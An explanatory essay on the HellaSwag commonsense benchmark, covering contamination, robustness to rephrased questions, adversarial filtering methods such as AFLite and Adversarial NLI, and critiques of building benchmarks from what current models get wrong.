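Contamination is another possible explanation. The validation questions have been public since 2019, so a model may have seen them and their answers in its training data. Chizhov and colleagues think this is not the main cause, because a model reciting memorised answers should be right, and many of the choices that stayed the same without the question were wrong. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, gave the same wrong answer with and without the question 26% of the time. They also found the pattern in models whose training data is open to inspection.

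That is good evidence that something besides memory affects small models' answers, but it is weaker for the models with the highest scores, which have few wrong answers to examine. When the researchers asked Qwen 2.5 to pick from all four endings, only 3% of its answers were wrong in the same way both times. Chizhov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out contamination in models whose training data is secret.

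### Changing the question

Trichelair and colleagues had altered Winograd questions to see whether models changed their answers to match. *HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) did something similar with HellaSwag, changing the situation or the form of the question. It turned 1,600 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, into 11,200 variants of seven kinds. In one original, a woman walks up to a barbell, bends down and grips it, and in the correct ending she lifts it over her head. One variant says that she lifts the barbell and asks what happened before. Others ask why she did it, put the sentences out of order, or add that she has forgotten her gloves and postponed her workout, so none of the endings fits.

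OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.6% on the English originals and 70.2% on the variants, while people scored 95.6% and 96.0%. All 41 models did worse on the variants, and GPT-4o was the most robust. Its score fell about half as much in Chinese, from 91.4% to 82.0%.

The results behind this average varied widely. Models had little trouble when Li and colleagues reworded the context and the right ending, which suggests that they had not merely memorised the original wording. But this variant kept the original distractors, so a model could still have answered correctly by rejecting badly written endings.

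In the hardest variant, models had to choose what the woman will *not* do, and the right answer was the absurd ending in which she "swings and lands in her arms". Average accuracy was 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the models were mostly choosing things she might do. They did fail to follow the question, but the question is also odd, because people who say what someone will not do usually mention something she might have done. Li and colleagues scored the open models by the probability they assigned to each ending, and adding "not" does not make an absurd ending probable.

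For almost every model, more than half of the loss came from two variants, one that used negation and one that changed the context so that a former distractor became correct. On the English variants, the open models averaged 44% when they answered directly and 62% when they saw three worked examples and reasoned step by step in English. GPT-4o and the other models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The study shows that a model could score close to 90% on HellaSwag and still fail on the same situations when the question took another form.

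### What the scores are still good for

Despite HellaSwag's other faults, its official answers are rarely wrong. Gemini rated another ending better than the official one in only 1.1% of validation questions. A model that understood everyday situations perfectly would therefore score very well, but a high score doesn't prove that a model understands them.

Chizhov and colleagues also grant that the test may give developers a useful engineering signal alongside other benchmarks. It is saturated for the strongest models, whose scores are too close to the ceiling to tell them apart, but it still separates small ones. Among the study's models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy ranged from about 41% to 70%. Developers can also run the test on a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four endings. This makes the test convenient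 for checking a model partway through training or comparing two sets of training data.

The developers of Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, two families of open models from 2025, still reported HellaSwag scores. In June 2026 Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and datasets, showed the number 247,000, apparently a count of recent downloads, beside HellaSwag.

The top score has also kept rising. In October 2026 LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, recorded 99.1% for a model from the internet company Cloudflare, which had used its own format for the questions. That may be higher than common sense alone can reach. Gemini found more than one correct ending in 8.0% of the validation questions. Someone who guessed between two equally good endings on those questions would lose about four points, plus about one more on questions where the official answer isn't the best. Their score would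 be roughly 95%, close to what both people and GPT-4 achieved. If Gemini's counts are about right, a model at 99% has probably learned something about which endings are in the answer key, either from how they are written or from having seen the questions before.

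## Must benchmarks change along with models? The claim and the objections

Zellers and colleagues expected models to outgrow their benchmarks. In the SWAG paper, they remarked only that researchers could run adversarial filtering again with better language models and filters. After BERT's success, they made the more general claim in the HellaSwag paper that benchmarks for hard tasks "cannot be static" and have to evolve with the best models. Their plan was that once models solved HellaSwag, researchers should "crowdsource another dataset, with the same exact format". A benchmark that researchers keep rebuilding this way is a co-evolving benchmark.

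The argument has four premises:

1. Models trained on a dataset learn its quirks, including quirks that have nothing to do with the task.
2. No fixed dataset is free of quirks that some later model will find.
3. Researchers can use newer models to filter those quirks out of the next version.
4. A task is solved only when nobody can build a harder version that people still find easy.

BERT scored high on SWAG even when it saw only the endings, which is good evidence that models learn quirks in a dataset. The premise that every fixed dataset has such quirks generalizes from a few cases, though HellaSwag's later history fits it. HellaSwag also showed that filtering with a newer model can work, at least once. A rebuilt benchmark only has to be useful for a while, and although HellaSwag had quirks of its own, such as bad grammar in the distractors, BERT could not use them to score well in 2019.

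Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, but it doesn't follow that researchers should choose new questions or answers because the best current model gets them wrong. Most of the objections are to that inference.

### When nobody can build a harder version

The premise Zellers and colleagues use about when a task counts as solved oddly implies that commonsense NLI would be solved once generators stopped making mistakes. They wrote that "until generation is solved, commonsense NLI will remain unsolved". If a generator wrote endings that people found just as plausible as the real ones, neither discriminators nor people could pick out the real ending. The human checkers would then reject nearly every distractor, leaving no usable questions. HellaSwag came fairly close to this with its video captions, on which people scored only 60% before the human check.

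That is partly reasonable, because a model that always writes a sensible next event must know a lot about what happens next. But researchers would have stopped rebuilding the benchmark for lack of bad endings, and nobody would have tested whether models could reject a bad ending from another source. Researchers could still ask a model to write bad endings on purpose, but when the Story Cloze team asked people to do that, the wording of the endings gave the answers away.

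Better generators also make the "Goldilocks" zone harder to find. Researchers need longer or more difficult text to get these generators to make mistakes, but in the HellaSwag experiments longer endings made it easier for BERT to identify the machine-written ones.

The rule can also fail in the other direction. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, note that if a model makes any errors, a test could be built entirely from them. Say a model answers 99% of a million questions correctly. The 10,000 it misses would fill a test set as big as HellaSwag's, and the model would score zero on it. But if the answer key is wrong on 1% of the million, even a perfect model would be marked wrong on 10,000 questions. A harder version of a benchmark therefore means little unless people can reliably answer it.

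### Replacing answers and selecting questions

Researchers use the name "adversarial filtering" for two different procedures. SWAG and HellaSwag keep a question's context and true ending but replace its wrong endings. Both projects also dropped some contexts, but they based those decisions on people's judgments of the endings. Later methods use a model's mistakes to decide which questions to keep.

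One of these is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a large set of Winograd-style pronoun questions. It needs no generator, and it doesn't retrain a large model in every round. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then worked out the theory and tested it more widely. Zellers and Choi were among the authors. AFLite works like this:

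1. Fine-tune a model such as RoBERTa on a small part of the dataset and set that part aside. Use the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining questions at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it answer the other.
3. Give each question $i$ a predictability score:

$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{\text{correct answers to } i \text{ by classifiers not trained on it}}{\text{all answers to } i \text{ by classifiers not trained on it}}$$

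4. Delete the questions with the highest scores, and repeat until too few questions score above a chosen threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

If 60 out of 64 classifiers answer a question correctly, for example, its score is 0.94 and it will probably go.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people search for examples that models got wrong. A worker saw a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label but fooled a model. The worker saw the model's answer at once and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other workers then checked the label. The target was BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two, with RoBERTa trained each time on the earlier rounds' examples. About 18% of the hypotheses in the first round were confirmed to have fooled the model, but only 8%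 to 9% in the later rounds. Nie and colleagues called the result a "moving post" and said they could always collect another round if models solved it.

### Different or better?

Bowman and Dahl treat all of these methods as adversarial filtering. One of their objections is that it can reward a model for being different from the filter model (the one whose mistakes determine which examples stay), even if it is no better.

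Suppose models A and B each miss 100 questions out of 1,000, but only 20 of the same ones. If researchers use A as the filter and keep only the 100 questions it missed, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although both scored 90% on the full set. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the filter model's pretraining data, so that the new model makes different mistakes.

The Adversarial NLI results show something like this. All three models in the table had the same training data, including questions from every round. XLNet was a competing model with a different design from BERT and RoBERTa.

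| Round | Target model | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 57.4% | 67.6% | 73.8% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 48.3% | 50.7% | 48.9% |
| 3 | RoBERTa | 43.5% | 48.3% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa scored 16 points higher than BERT on the questions that workers had written to fool BERT, but less than one point higher on those written to fool RoBERTa, where XLNet overtook it. The later rounds were harder for every model, which may have narrowed the gaps between scores, but that wouldn't explain why XLNet overtook RoBERTa.

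Phang, Chen, Bowman and colleagues then tested the problem on a larger scale in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They ran AFLite with 18 different filter models on the evaluation questions of four datasets. Stronger filters generally made the questions harder for every model, as intended, but the ranking of the 18 models changed with the choice of filter. A model's rank never improved on questions filtered with its own pretrained version, and it usually fell by several places, except among the weakest models.

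Some of the instability may be noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, where chance is about 33%, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. But noise doesn't explain why the filter model so consistently fell relative to other models.

Zellers and colleagues reply that BERT-Large ranked first on HellaSwag even though it had been used as the filter. BERT-Large, GPT and ESIM+ELMo also finished in the same order as on SWAG. But no other model in May 2019 was as strong as BERT-Large, so filtering against it could have lowered its score substantially and still left it in first place.

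Part of RoBERTa's improvement over BERT on HellaSwag in the summer of 2019 may have come from the test's being unusually hard for BERT. Phang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. They also report ordinary scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, two multiple-choice commonsense tests that nobody had filtered against a model. RoBERTa-Large beat BERT-Large by 16.6 points on Cosmos QA and 11.9 on SocialIQA, compared with 37.9 on HellaSwag. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in other ways.

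### What filtering removes

Bowman and Dahl also object that filtering can remove skills from a test. If the filter model handles negation well, most questions about negation disappear, and a new model that can't handle negation loses few points. This is a serious problem for methods that select whole questions. It affects SWAG and HellaSwag less, because a situation stays in the test even when BERT handles it well.

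Adversarially filtered benchmarks can still lose some kinds of wrong answer. SWAG's small discriminators relied mostly on style, but HellaSwag's discriminator, BERT, could also reject a distractor because it made no sense in the situation. The filter replaced such distractors just as it replaced ones with bad grammar. The stronger discriminator removed more artifacts, but probably also more legitimate tests of common sense.

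Le Bras and colleagues defend AFLite with evidence that models can learn more from the examples it keeps. They trained RoBERTa on all 550,000 SNLI training examples, on the 182,000 that AFLite kept, and on a random sample of 182,000. They tested each version on HANS, a set of questions meant to catch models that rely on shared words and sentence structure. On one part of HANS, accuracy was 28.2% after training on the full data, 46.3% after the filtered data and 19.6% after the random sample. Results on other tests were more mixed, and with images, training on the full set was clearly better than training on the filtered one.

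This is good evidence that AFLite can improve training data. It is weaker evidence about test data, where the question is whether a higher score still means a better model. Stricter filtering of SNLI lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92.6% to 62.6%, but it also lowered human accuracy from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may remove genuinely easy questions along with those made easy by an artifact.

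The fall in human accuracy fits another finding by Phang and colleagues. In SNLI and MultiNLI, where five people had labeled each evaluation question, stronger filter models tended to leave a larger share of questions on which those people disagreed. Such questions may be ambiguous, mislabeled or just difficult. Phang and colleagues think these questions could still be useful if researchers scored models on predicting the spread of human answers, but ordinary accuracy counts only the majority's answer as right.

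This objection is weaker against HellaSwag. Its filter also favored ambiguous questions, but people checked the questions afterwards and removed most of the ambiguous ones. Adversarial NLI also had people check its test questions, but AFLite has no such step.

Bowman and Dahl would rather improve benchmarks directly, with fixed test sets that cover the full range of skills, have reliable answers, are large enough to separate good models and don't reward social bias. This would avoid the unfairness to the filter model, but it would be expensive. They estimate that distinguishing 98.0% accuracy from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as distinguishing 80% from 81%. Having ten people label each of 500,000 examples would cost over $1 million, compared with $23,000 for SWAG.

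### Can the filters ever win?

Roy Schwartz, who co-wrote the SWAG paper, later came to oppose adversarial filtering. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes an arms race in which researchers filter datasets more aggressively and developers respond with bigger models. Models essentially solved SWAG, HellaSwag and four other filtered datasets within a year or two. On WinoGrande, for example, accuracy rose from 79% to 90%. The speed alone doesn't show that the models were exploiting quirks in the datasets, since they were also improving in general.

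Their theoretical argument is that filtering too little leaves clues in the data, while filtering too much leaves nothing to learn. They illustrate this with XOR, a function of two inputs that equals 1 when exactly one input is 1.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | XOR label | Label in the added copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the original four examples, neither input predicts the label by itself, since $P(y=1 \mid x_1=0) = P(y=1 \mid x_1=1) = 1/2$ and the same is true of $x_2$. The two inputs together determine the label, and a model should learn that combination. Suppose a researcher also treats pairs of inputs as possible clues and balances them by adding a copy of every example with the opposite label. Then $P(y=1 \mid x_1, x_2) = 1/2$ for every pair, and no model can learn to predict the label from the inputs.

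The words "not" and "bad" may each be uninformative about whether a review is positive, while "not bad" is informative. If researchers balance only single words, a model can still memorize pairs of words. If they balance every combination up to the length of the longest text, no signal remains. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a useful point in between and whether a filter could find it.

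The example shows that complete balancing destroys a dataset, but Zellers and colleagues never intended to balance HellaSwag completely, because people had to be able to answer the final questions. If a filter model had excellent common sense, the distractors that still fooled it would mostly be ones that people also found plausible, and the human check would reject them. The process would then stop, which is how Zellers and colleagues proposed to recognize a solved task. On this view, what Schwartz and Stanovsky call a lost battle would mean that the task had been solved.

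Their other argument, that filtering can remove common sense, is harder to answer. Common sense consists largely of defaults, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A default can fail, because someone may dislike a particular gift, but a reader with no other information should still use it. A filter that removes every correlation between gifts and happiness removes this knowledge too. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing removes some bad correlations and can help models generalize, but they would prefer richer contexts, models that can decline to answer, and less fine-tuning on large training sets. Less fine-tuning gives a model fewer chances to learn a dataset's quirks, but it does not fully solve the problem. Recent models that were never fine-tuned on HellaSwag often choose the same ending with or without the question.

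### What HellaSwag's authors built next

In April 2020, 11 months after the first HellaSwag scores, four of the benchmark's five authors published a very different one. The best HellaSwag score was still about ten points below the human score, so it had not reached the point at which they had proposed to build a replacement. The HellaSwag website still ranked models on the 2019 questions when GPT-4 came close to the human score in March 2023.

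The new benchmark, *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020), had models write advice instead of choosing among answers, and it used no filter. The models replied to 200 requests for advice that people had posted on Reddit in the previous two weeks. One came from a student who panics around dead animals and whose teacher insists on a dissection. Three crowd workers judged whether each model's reply was more helpful than the top-rated human reply. A model passes if its advice is at least as helpful overall. Workers preferred T5's advice 14.5% of the time, even though T5 had trained on about 600,000 pieces of advice, and GPT-3's 4% of the time. They preferred the second-highest-rated human reply 41% of the time.

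In this paper Zellers and colleagues were more doubtful about their earlier method. They allowed that perhaps nobody can build a dataset entirely free of artifacts, or tell when they have succeeded. They also argued that multiple choice itself encourages shortcuts. If $Y$ is the correct answer and $A$ is whatever a model has learned to extract from a question, then

$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A) \le H(Y)$$

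where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer and $I(A;Y)$ is how much of it $A$ removes. With four equally likely options, $H(Y)$ is only two bits, so a model can score perfectly after extracting very little from the text. The bound doesn't show that those two bits are easy to get. Whether a long proof is correct is a one-bit question, and answering it can take years. But it does explain why a model in training has no need to learn more than whatever separates the options.

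TuringAdvice is also designed to change over time, but it uses recently posted requests for advice, regardless of what current models get wrong. This avoids putting any particular model at a disadvantage, and no model can have memorized a request posted last week. However, every model needs a new round of human judging, which cost about $400, and scores from different rounds may not be strictly comparable.

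Yonatan Bisk, the HellaSwag author who did not work on TuringAdvice, also moved toward a broader view of language. Bowman and Dahl list papers by Bisk and by Zellers among those calling for more attention to grounding, the connection between language and things outside the text.

### Selecting questions against models in 2025 and 2026

Selecting questions that current models get wrong is now common, and it still has its old problems. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from 2025, excluded any question that a leading model answered correctly, according to the University of Sydney (2026). *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that a close review of 99 of its physics questions found 16 with reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. This is consistent with filtering favoring faulty questions, although the review did not compare them with unfiltered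 ones. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a milder rule, which accepted a question if no more than three of five current models could answer it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, chose simple questions that a leading model would be surprising to see fail, and grouped them into families of four related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when scoring required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the prompts in a family. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore comes from stricter scoring, which researchers can apply without searching for questions that models cannot answer.
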